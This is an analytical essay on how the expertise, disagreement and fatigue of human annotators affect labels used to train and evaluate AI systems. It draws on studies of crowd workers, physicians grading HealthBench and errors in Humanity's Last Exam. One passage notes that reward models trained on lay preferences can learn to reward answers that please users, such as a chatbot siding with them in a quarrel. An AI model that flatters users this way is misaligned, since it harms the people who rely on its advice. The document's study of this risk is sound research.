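P(correct choice) = σ(k + c) if the correct answer sounds more confident, and σ(k − c) if the incorrect one does

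In an invented example, a specialist has k = 2 and c = 0.5, and a crowd worker has k = 0.3 and c = 1.

| | Correct answer sounds more confident | Incorrect answer sounds more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 92% | 82% |
| Crowd worker | 79% | 33% |

If the correct answer sounds more confident in nine pairs out of ten, the crowd worker is right 74% of the time and the specialist 91%. If it sounds more confident in only half the pairs, the crowd worker's accuracy drops to 56%, but the specialist's drops only to 87%. The same crowd worker can therefore look competent on one batch of items and do little better than chance on another. Hiring more people like her would lower accuracy on the pairs where the wrong answer sounds more confident, from 33% for one worker to 26% for a majority vote of three working independently.

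Few of these comparisons separate lack of knowledge from lack of effort, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers a clue. In that study, 165 American crowd workers labeled texts with copying and pasting disabled, to make it harder to use a chatbot. Their agreement with the study's own human coders was consistently low. But they disagreed with one another more on texts that had split the coders than on texts the coders agreed on unanimously. The difference was 10 percentage points in Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random from those given to a text will differ. People who clicked without reading would have disagreed equally on both kinds of text, so at least some of these workers were reading and still reached different answers from the coders.

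### Claimed and measured expertise

Researchers who need annotators with particular knowledge can use crowdsourcing platforms to filter workers by the skills they list on their profiles. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested this kind of filter on a linguistics task. Annotators read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it referred to a group, to nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. Hartmann used his own answers as the reference, and a colleague with expertise in linguistics had agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83.

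The 73 annotators each labelled 48 comments, which took about an hour. All were women aged 20 to 27, because earlier research had found that young women were especially likely to use the singular "they". The two groups of crowd workers came from Prolific, were native English speakers and earned £15 an hour. Hartmann chose the students from those who had done well in linguistics classes at a local university, and nearly all had learned English as a second language.

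| Group | Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Crowd workers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Selected local students | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts were no more accurate than the other crowd workers, but this doesn't mean that knowing linguistics is useless for the task. Hartmann took Prolific's "English language" category to mean linguistics, but someone who simply speaks and writes English well could reasonably have ticked the same box. Prolific had too few eligible people to require a linguistics degree as well. Judging by their comments, some of the 41 had studied linguistics, but the label on their profiles did not distinguish them from those who hadn't.

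The students were about 12 points more accurate than the crowd workers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). If the groups were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Seven students are too few to show whether the difference is real. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. The students worked in a spreadsheet while the crowd workers used an online form, two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, and the students may have tried harder because a local researcher recruited them. Still, being native speakers clearly did not give the crowd workers a decisive advantage.

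Hartmann then tried to get better labels from the people already recruited. Annotators could not resolve four comments in each set of 48 without opening a link to the original Reddit discussion, so these comments served as attention checks. Hartmann removed annotators who scored below chance on them and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 18 crowd workers and two students had an average accuracy of 78.5%.

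Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because keeping the top scorers in any group raises its average. A fairer test would have chosen annotators by their answers to some comments and measured their accuracy on others. The procedure also discarded five of the seven students, even though the students had a higher average score than the people it kept. It probably removed some annotators who were doing well on the ordinary comments but hadn't opened the links.

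A majority vote among all the self-declared experts and students worked better than selecting individuals. It gave the right label for 86.2% of comments, which was higher than the average student's accuracy but lower than the best student's 95.7%.

Someone else had already assessed the expertise of the students, the professional translators and the counselling trainees, whether through grades, admission to a programme or paid work. Expertise that annotators claim by ticking a box on a profile has not been checked in this way, and the claim may bring them better-paid work, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. A short set of gold items from the task itself would measure the relevant skill more directly than either self-reports or grades.

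### Where the gap closes

On simple tasks, a few crowd workers can replace an expert at very little cost. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, using five language tasks that already had expert labels. They collected ten answers per item from Mechanical Turk workers and paid $25.82 for all 21,690 answers.

In one task, crowd workers read a paragraph containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of a foreign country or the president of the United States. The majority vote disagreed with the expert label on one of 177 paragraphs, and the crowd was right, because the expert label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as a company executive. In another task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. The combined votes of ten workers matched the expert labels 89.7% of the time,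 while experts in earlier studies had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.

The crowd had more trouble with emotions. Workers rated how strongly a headline expressed emotions such as anger, fear and joy. A single worker's ratings correlated less with the experts' (0.43 on average) than one expert's did with the others' (0.58). Snow and colleagues then averaged the workers' ratings and found that it took four workers on average to match one expert. The number ranged from two for anger, disgust and sadness to nine for surprise, and ten workers were not enough for fear.

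Averaging worked less well for Kumar and colleagues. Their crowd averages were still less reliable than the experts, probably because many workers shared a generous idea of what counts as support.

Crowd workers also agree more with experts when the cues are visible. Whether a reply stays on topic is fairly easy to see, and Kumar and colleagues' crowd matched the experts on this question with a kappa of 0.56, about as well as the experts matched each other (0.44 to 0.58). On whether a reply would make someone feel "seen", the crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.14, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 among the experts. But the crowd did not always match the experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across all 21 questions, the correlation between the two kinds of agreement was only 0.17.

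Training helped on some questions more than others. In one of the four datasets, the crowd workers had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice annotations. Their agreement with the experts on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern was 0.70, higher than the agreement between any two experts. Their agreement was 0.51 on whether the reply explored the other person's experiences, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.74 or more. The workers tended to overrate replies here too. For example, they gave the highest rating to the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", which the experts considered a rather superficial attempt to learn more.

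*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the form of the question matters, because it used the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews for an easier and a harder task. In the easier task, annotators chose from five fixed categories, such as food or price, and marked the opinion about each as positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. In the harder task, they also highlighted the exact words that each opinion was about. Three crowd workers and three students labelled every sentence in each task, and the researchers took the majority answer. A doctoral student experienced in this kind of work made an expert version by revising an existing set of labels.

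The researchers trained several language models on each version and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experts had labelled. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the correct labels that a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct.

| Training labels | Easier task: fixed categories | Harder task: highlighting words |
|---|---|---|
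| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Expert labels improved a fine-tuned version of Llama, an openly available language model, by less than one point over crowd labels on the easier task and by six points on the harder one. One of the other models gained almost 13 points on the harder task. Crowd workers often highlighted too much text or split a phrase into separate words. The comparison somewhat favours the expert, who started from existing labels and had worked on the original dataset. But that advantage applies to both tasks, so it can't easily explain why the gap was so much wider on the harder one.

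On the easier task, the students were less consistent than the crowd workers. Two students had misread the guidelines and marked every category that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. This lowered the students' overall agreement to an F1 score of 63. Donhauser and colleagues then added a warning about the mistake to the crowd workers' instructions, and the crowd workers reached 79.

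## Where specialists disagree, err or are the wrong judges

Most of the comparisons between crowd workers and specialists counted the specialist's answer as correct. But specialists often disagree with each other. The question may be hard, or may leave out something the answer depends on. The specialists may belong to different schools of practice, as when one surgeon operates early and another prefers to wait. Or one of them may be wrong. The reason matters to a developer because a majority vote helps correct random mistakes, but when the disagreement is between two schools, it hides the view of the smaller one.

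### Programmers judging code that works either way

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 programmers compared 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The programs in each pair were meant to solve the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments, the division into functions, the computing time or memory needed, or readability. The programmers, recruited on Prolific, had computer science degrees and backgrounds in software engineering, and had made no mistakes on a test of eight pairs. The test checked whether they could see the differences, for example by asking which program had more comments, not which version they preferred.

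Three programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. Two ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. The average difference was 1.93 for comments and 1.49 for readability. Ratings chosen uniformly at random would differ by about 1.94 points on average.

On comments, the programmers' ratings were about as far apart as random ratings would be. Their readability ratings were closer together, but this may not mean that they agreed more, because ratings also move closer together if everyone avoids the ends of the scale. A chance-corrected statistic would have helped settle this, but Mokhova and colleagues left such statistics out because they considered the judgements subjective.

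Taste and working habits are the obvious explanation. In a separate survey, 25 software engineers confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four choices. But some of the disagreement may have had other causes. One pair of programs chose which items to pack for the highest total value under a weight limit. The slower program tried every combination, and the faster one used a standard shortcut. One programmer slightly preferred the faster program because it would cope better with many items, while the other two preferred the slower one. They may have assumed that there would be too few items for speed to matter much. Another possible reason is that the task description asked for both the best value and the list of chosen items, and according to GPT-5, which rated the same pairs, only the slower program gave the list.

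Some programmers may also have missed details like this. In the pilot study they compared about 90 pairs an hour, which left them about 40 seconds to read two programs and choose one.

### Business experts, three months later

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. Three were language technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. They scored the proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, market size, competitive advantage and whether anyone needed the product.

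About three months later, Lin and colleagues asked the experts to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% went up by one point and 25% went down by one. The researchers suggest that experts' standards change as they gain experience or reconsider their criteria, but random variation would produce a similar pattern. They don't report how many scores they collected, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. A one-point shift also doesn't always change a preference label, since two proposals that both gain a point stay in the same order.

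The evidence that the experts differed is indirect, because Lin and colleagues didn't report how often two experts gave the same proposal the same score. They measured how well a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted each expert's scores. With no examples to learn from, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Random guessing would beat 2% on any ordinary scale, so the model must have been consistently too generous or too harsh for that expert. The experts therefore seem to have used the scale quite differently, but this could mean that some were stricter, not that they preferred different proposals.

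The experts also wrote down their criteria, which the researchers expected to help the model. But when they added these criteria to a model already adjusted with a few examples and a description of the expert's background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose by two points for the other. Lin and colleagues think experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they described their reasons differently after the fact. The model, a small one from 2024, may also have been bad at applying written criteria. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about interviewing a few specialists, writing down their rules and giving them to cheaper annotators.

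### Physicians grading health answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. To check its grading, physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then marked whether the response met a single criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, which 186 physicians made across 29,511 cases. Exactly two physicians graded 94% of the cases.

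The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). A kappa-style correction for chance gives an agreement score of roughly 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.35), which is modest for qualified people answering a yes-or-no question.

The disagreement did not come mainly from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. This share combines physicians' differing views of the case with each physician's own inconsistency, and the two can't be separated because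 no physician graded the same case twice.

Borgohain and Mariathas found one clue in the part of the dataset where physicians, in a separate group process, had labelled each user's question by the kind of uncertainty it involved.

| Kind of question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

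Physicians disagreed no more on questions without a settled medical answer than on questions with one. They were grading a response, not answering the question themselves, so two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response correctly described the evidence as mixed. When the user left out an important detail, such as their age or their other medicines, each physician may have filled the gap with a different assumption, as the programmers may have done with the number of items.

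The physicians may also have graded these incomplete questions on different criteria, which could explain part of the gap. The labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Clearer questions would probably reduce disagreement, but most of it remains unexplained.

### Wrong answers in an exam that experts wrote

Taste should matter much less in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each question was supposed to have one clear answer that other specialists would accept, and reviewers with graduate degrees checked the submissions.

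Many of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam turned out to be doubtful. FutureHouse, which develops AI research tools, used an AI research agent and independent specialists to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

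Quick reviewing contributed to the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

The organizers' selection method probably made the problem worse. They accepted a question for human review only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer. A model that answers correctly will "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so questions with wrong answers are more likely to pass this filter. The organizers logged about 70,000 submission attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Suppose that 5% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and that the models never happened to give it. All 3,500 would pass, so specialists who were right 95% of the time would have sent reviewers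 a set of questions with 27% of the answers wrong. The same thing can happen when a developer collects only the items on which a model and a specialist disagree.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba later checked the whole exam (*HLE-Verified*, 2026). They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions fixed only the wording, the notation or the worked solution. But among the questions that didn't pass the first check, the reviewers judged 37% of the official answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be incorrect.

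On questions where the team changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Some of the rise came from how the questions were selected, because the reviewers used AI models' answers to help find suspicious ones. Even so, the model was often marked wrong on the original exam when it was right by the revised answers.

Some of the errors were plain mistakes, such as a physics answer that gave a negative value for an energy that has to be positive. A question about a method for speeding up language models is less clear. In this method, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model would accept a draft if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because chips round numbers a little differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%,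 which is what the formula gives. That is the better answer to a question about theory, but an engineer measuring a real system might well see the lower figure.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Repeating items can show how much of the disagreement comes from specialists' own inconsistency. Suppose two specialists have the same underlying view on every yes-or-no item, but each departs from it at random 10% of the time. They will disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the items. If one of them judges all the items twice, she will contradict herself on 18% as well, because her two attempts differ from each other in the same way as two people's attempts do. So if two specialists disagree with each other on 30% of items but with themselves on only 18%, at least some of the difference between them must be lasting. (This assumes that they don't remember their first answers.)

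In studies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists' agreement on borderline breast biopsies was 48%, and pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but they are close enough to suggest that individual pathologists' inconsistency on hard cases explains much of the disagreement, and more of it than differences between schools of practice do.

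A lasting disagreement might come from a mistaken belief rather than a school of practice. Asking the same question again won't show which, since people repeat their answers in both cases. It helps to ask each specialist for reasons and then look for evidence that ought to settle the matter, such as a calculation or a clinical trial. The physicist with the negative energy should change the answer once someone redoes the calculation. The two surgeons may accept all the same studies and still disagree about when to operate, because one worries more about complications and the other about delay. If specialists belong to different schools, the same people should also take the same sides across many cases that raise the same issue.

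If a question is missing a detail, the simplest way to test whether that caused the disagreement is to add it. If the physicians then agree, they had probably been interpreting the question differently. If they still disagree and say they are unsure, the question is probably hard. Several of these causes can be present at once, and the usual two or three labels per item are too few to tell which ones apply. A developer could instead run these checks on a few hundred items and use the results to decide how to treat the rest.

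### What the annotator is there to do

Even specialists who agree may be the wrong people to ask. Pharmacists can say what a drug does, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether a joke about it is offensive. Coyne argues that developers often confuse the three roles that annotators can play.

In the first role, extension, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every response. The designers can overrule a label simply because they disagree with it, since the aim was to reproduce the designers' judgement. In the second, annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, even if they dislike the answer. In the third role, annotators have authority. They settle a question on behalf of the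 public, somewhat as a legislature does, and their decision counts because of whom they represent, not because they are more likely to be right.

| Role | Whom to choose | What disagreement between annotators means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Somebody has misread the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Somebody is wrong |
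| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Opinions differ, and the split is itself the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

The roles can undermine each other. A developer that recruits a cross-section of the public and then removes everyone who disagrees with its own staff no longer has one. High agreement is a poor target when the purpose is to learn how much opinions differ. Vague instructions can also leave annotators unsure which role they have. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to ensure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they may not have known whether to apply OpenAI's idea of harm, the public's or their own.

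Authority is the hardest role for annotators to fill. Coyne thinks they could have it only if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Three people who happen to be available on Prolific are not such a sample, and few developers have agreed to be bound.

### One medical answer, three questions

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing annotators for each part separately. For example, a chatbot might answer the earlier question about whether someone on warfarin can take ibuprofen by saying that taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the user should ask a pharmacist about a different painkiller.

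Whether an answer about a drug dose is correct is a question of fact, so a pharmacist or physician should judge it. If two of them disagree, the developer should find out why before taking a vote. One may have had a single tablet in mind and the other a daily dose, in which case the question needs to specify which it means.

Whether patients will understand the reply is also a factual question, but a pharmacist is badly placed to answer it because she already knows what the reply means. Lay readers can show whether it is clear. Asking them what they would do next is a better test than asking whether the reply seems clear, since people can feel that they have understood something when they haven't. If they say that Advil would be fine, the reply has failed, because Advil is a brand of ibuprofen.

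It is harder to say who should decide how much risk is acceptable. One reply might be that users should never combine the drugs. Another might be that a doctor sometimes allows it with extra precautions, which would help some people in pain but might lead others to try it on their own. Specialists can estimate how many people each reply would harm, but their expertise alone can't settle how much extra harm is worth accepting for better pain relief and fuller information. In Coyne's terms, the developer could decide this itself and take responsibility, or give the decision to a representative group.

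Separate labels also prevent a clear but wrong reply from being preferred for its clarity, but the developer still has to combine them. Requiring a reply to be correct before its clarity counts seems sensible for drug interactions, though it would be too strict if the error were trivial. Coyne leaves the weighting open and notes that any single score already includes a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it.

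### The case for lay judgement, and a reply

The best argument for lay judgement is that users know things about themselves that specialists don't, such as whether a reply answered what they meant to ask and whether its tone put them off. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the people seeking emotional support agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. Coyne adds that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to recruit annotators with varied life experience as well as varied qualifications. Fairness is another argument for lay judgement, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and a small group of professionals has no obvious right to decide for all of them how cautious or blunt a reply should be.

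Users may, however, prefer answers that harm them. Someone who wants to take ibuprofen will probably like the answer that permits it. They may also like a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel, and the lay annotators in Chi and colleagues' study often failed to notice when a chatbot did this. A reward model trained on such preferences will learn to reward answers that please people when they read them, regardless of what happens afterwards.

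This is a serious objection to using lay preferences as evidence of what is true or safe, but a weaker one to lay judgement about values, because many harmful preferences depend on missing information. The person who liked the reassuring answer presumably doesn't want a stomach bleed. If annotators read a pharmacist's account of the risk before choosing between the replies, their choices will be better evidence of what they value. Some will still choose a reply that a physician would consider too permissive. The physician and the annotators may then agree on all the facts, in which case the physician's training doesn't establish which of them is right.

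Information won't solve every case, since people also knowingly choose things they later regret. Asking users again after a week or a month would help find these cases, but it takes longer and costs more than collecting a preference on the spot.

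## Fatigue and loss of vigilance over a working session

An annotator who knows the subject and understands the question may still judge worse in the fourth hour than in the first. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because people use "fatigue" for several different changes that show up differently in the data.

### What "fatigue" can mean

A vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare or subtle targets as they spend longer on a task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They got worse after half an hour, and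 he recommended 30-minute shifts. An annotator who checks hundreds of mostly harmless responses for the occasional dangerous one has a similar job.

Decision fatigue is the claimed tendency to make worse or simpler decisions after making many others. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning behind this claim in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. Weighing evidence takes effort, and effort becomes more unpleasant the longer it lasts, so a tired person gathers less information and relies more on what they already expected. A tired annotator would then give her usual answer or the safest one.

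Boredom is a reluctance to keep attending to dull work, and it can set in long before fatigue does. Drift is a change in the standard that an annotator applies. After reading 400 chatbot replies, she may think that a helpful reply should be shorter than she thought at the start. This can happen while she is fully alert, and a night's sleep won't reverse it.

| | Speed | Labels | Agreement with others | After a rest |
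|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Often slower | Fewer rare problems found | Falls on items that contain a problem | Recovers |
| Decision fatigue | Probably faster | More usual or safe answers | Falls, unless everyone has the same default | Recovers |
| Boredom | Probably faster | Longer runs of one label | Falls | May not recover until the task changes |
| Drift | No particular change | Steady shift towards some labels | Falls between people who labelled at different times | Doesn't recover |

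These predictions are rough. Andersson and colleagues, who studied nurses on a telephone line, declined to predict whether fatigue would shorten calls because nurses asked fewer questions, or lengthen them because nurses thought more slowly. Speed is also a poor sign of fatigue because practice makes people faster too.

Even a plain fall in detections has two possible explanations. An annotator may have become worse at telling bad responses from good ones, or she may now want stronger evidence before she flags anything. Signal detection theory measures the two separately:

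d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of bad responses that she flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good responses that she flags by mistake. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to flag. Here is an invented example:

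| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, more reluctant to flag | 71% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Later, worse at discriminating | 71% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.2 |

In both later cases she misses 29 of every 100 bad responses instead of 20. A developer can tell which change took place only from her false alarms, and testing annotators solely on bad responses doesn't measure those.

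### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent record of declining agreement between annotators. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana (spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana), labelled 3,565 tweets in the language as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, discussing their disagreements, and then worked separately through seven batches of about 500 between mid-March and late May. The software recorded the time of every label.

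Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The researchers used a version of kappa that assumes a guess is equally likely to be any of the labels. With five labels, these values mean that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and about 68% in the seventh. Kappa for the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale but does not show the decline.

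The students also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds between labels in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The sharpest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64 between the fourth and fifth batches, came after speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets that divided them as on tweets on which they all agreed. Longer tweets produced only slightly more disagreement than short ones, so harder material is an unlikely cause of the fall.

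The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, mostly because of two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of "autopilot", but run length also depends on how common each label is. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run is about 1 / (1 − Σp²), where p is each label's share. The final mix in this dataset was roughly 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. A batch with 5% positive, 35% negative and 60% neutral would give 1.9, even if the student read every tweet carefully. Longer runs could mean that later tweets were different, or that a student's standard had drifted. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would show how much of the increase the label mix doesn't explain.

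By far the strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. That change alone could produce most of the decline. A batch with two thirds of its items from the top row of the table and the rest from the middle rows would have a kappa of 0.92, while a batch entirely from the bottom row would have a kappa of 0.65.

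The reason the gap matters is less clear. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same moment have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. Or the labels may not have been independent. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but three people who reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times may well have been sitting together, and they may have talked. This explanation fits the figures rather well. Kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, then stays at 0.80 for gaps of up to a day. Tiredness and personal standards should not change so much in a few minutes and then so little over the following hours. Discussion can have an effect of this size, as it did among OpenAI's researchers.

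University deadlines are another confound. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. Busy students spread their work over more days, and they may also have been more tired or less interested. The gaps, the deadlines, the number of tweets already labelled and perhaps the amount of talking all changed together, so the effect of fatigue can't be isolated. Without gold items or repeated tweets, there is also no way to tell whether the later labels were worse or just more independent. And because the decline took ten weeks, it provides little evidence about what happens within one session.

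### Crowd workers who stay

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found almost no decline over much longer stretches of work. They followed Mechanical Turk workers who described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about photographs, or checked those questions and answers. The busiest 1% of describers each worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days. The researchers focused on people who had finished at least 100 tasks, which took five hours or more, and compared their work at the start and end of their time on the tasks.

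Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. Checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, while their time per item fell from 4.5 seconds to 3.4. Practice would produce this combination of faster work and steady accuracy. The writing became a little more repetitive, and about 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers came to rely on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture, a form of satisficing that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

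Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were steady by nature or were aiming for the lowest acceptable standard. They asked 1,134 people to check descriptions such as "the zebras have stripes". Some had to get 96% of the test items right to be sure of payment, and others 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group. The stricter standard mainly changed who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% standard and could see their own score, 200 stopped once they fell below it.

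When people leave because a job is going badly, the remaining workers look stable. Only 657 of the 2,674 describers and 177 of the 3,913 checkers reached 100 tasks. The comparison also can't show a dip within a session, because a worker's "start" and "end" each covered many sittings at different times of day. Contract annotators with fixed hours may have more in common with the Setswana students, who had a set number of tweets to get through, than with crowd workers, who can stop at any time.

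Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, came closer to testing a single session. They offered an "endurance task" to 26 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed an entry test. The task covered ten news articles with four summaries each and took about an hour. Seven workers never started and another seven dropped out. The 12 who finished agreed with each other moderately, with an alpha of 0.40. The researchers checked for a poor start by leaving out the first two articles, which made little difference, but they didn't report whether agreement fell towards the end.

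Even if they had, an hour's work from a dozen people might have been too little to show it. After five articles, the confidence interval for kappa ran from −0.18 to 0.44, so the ratings could still have been no better than chance. After ten, it ran from 0.09 to 0.42. If it takes most of an hour to establish that workers are doing better than chance, the same hour is too little to show whether they got slightly worse in the last ten minutes.

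The case that non-specialist annotators get worse within a session is therefore weak. There is good evidence that people who choose to keep doing short, simple tasks remain accurate for months. We can't infer much from either result about comparing two long chatbot answers, which demands more reading and judgement.

### Judges before lunch

For specialists, the best data comes from courts and hospitals. Applying it to a physician or programmer who judges AI responses is an inference.

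The most famous evidence for decision fatigue is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost none by the end, and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally drained judges fell back on the easier decision of leaving things as they were. Refusals took less time than approvals (5.2 minutes against 7.4), and their written rulings were about half as long.

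Andersson and colleagues say critics have mainly argued that the effect was overestimated. One reason to suspect this is that the main graph combines sessions with different numbers of cases. Suppose every session lasts an hour. On a day of weak cases, a judge refuses every request at five minutes each and hears 12. On a day of strong cases, the judge grants every request at seven and a half minutes each and hears eight. Averaged over the two days, the judge grants half of the first eight requests and none of the ninth to twelfth, even without tiring.

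This can't explain the whole pattern, because Danziger and colleagues also found a drop in approvals between the first three cases of a session and the last three. Among men with no earlier prison sentence and a rehabilitation plan, judges granted 52% to 63% of the early requests, depending on time served, and 9% to 27% of the late ones. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 cases, but the drop is still large.

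The remaining doubt is about the order of the cases. The order depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers couldn't see how earlier hearings had gone. The seriousness of the crime and the time served didn't appear to vary with the order. But the case files didn't cover everything that might matter, such as how good the lawyer was. A later replication found a weaker version of the same pattern, and other studies of judges have had conflicting results.

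### Nurses at the end of a shift

For a stricter test, Andersson and colleagues fixed their predictions and methods, and a journal accepted the plan, before they had access to the data. The data came from a Swedish telephone service where nurses ask callers about their symptoms and rate, from 0 to 4, how urgently each one needs to be seen. If nurses suffer from decision fatigue, they should more often give their own usual rating for the caller's type of complaint. They should also give higher ratings, since sending a caller to hospital is the cautious choice.

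Two shifts overlap in the afternoon. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, so their callers should have been similar. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher on average, equivalent to raising one call in 14 by one level. Their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher, with a plausible range from 6% lower to 20% higher. When the researchers compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, the differences were small and in the opposite direction.

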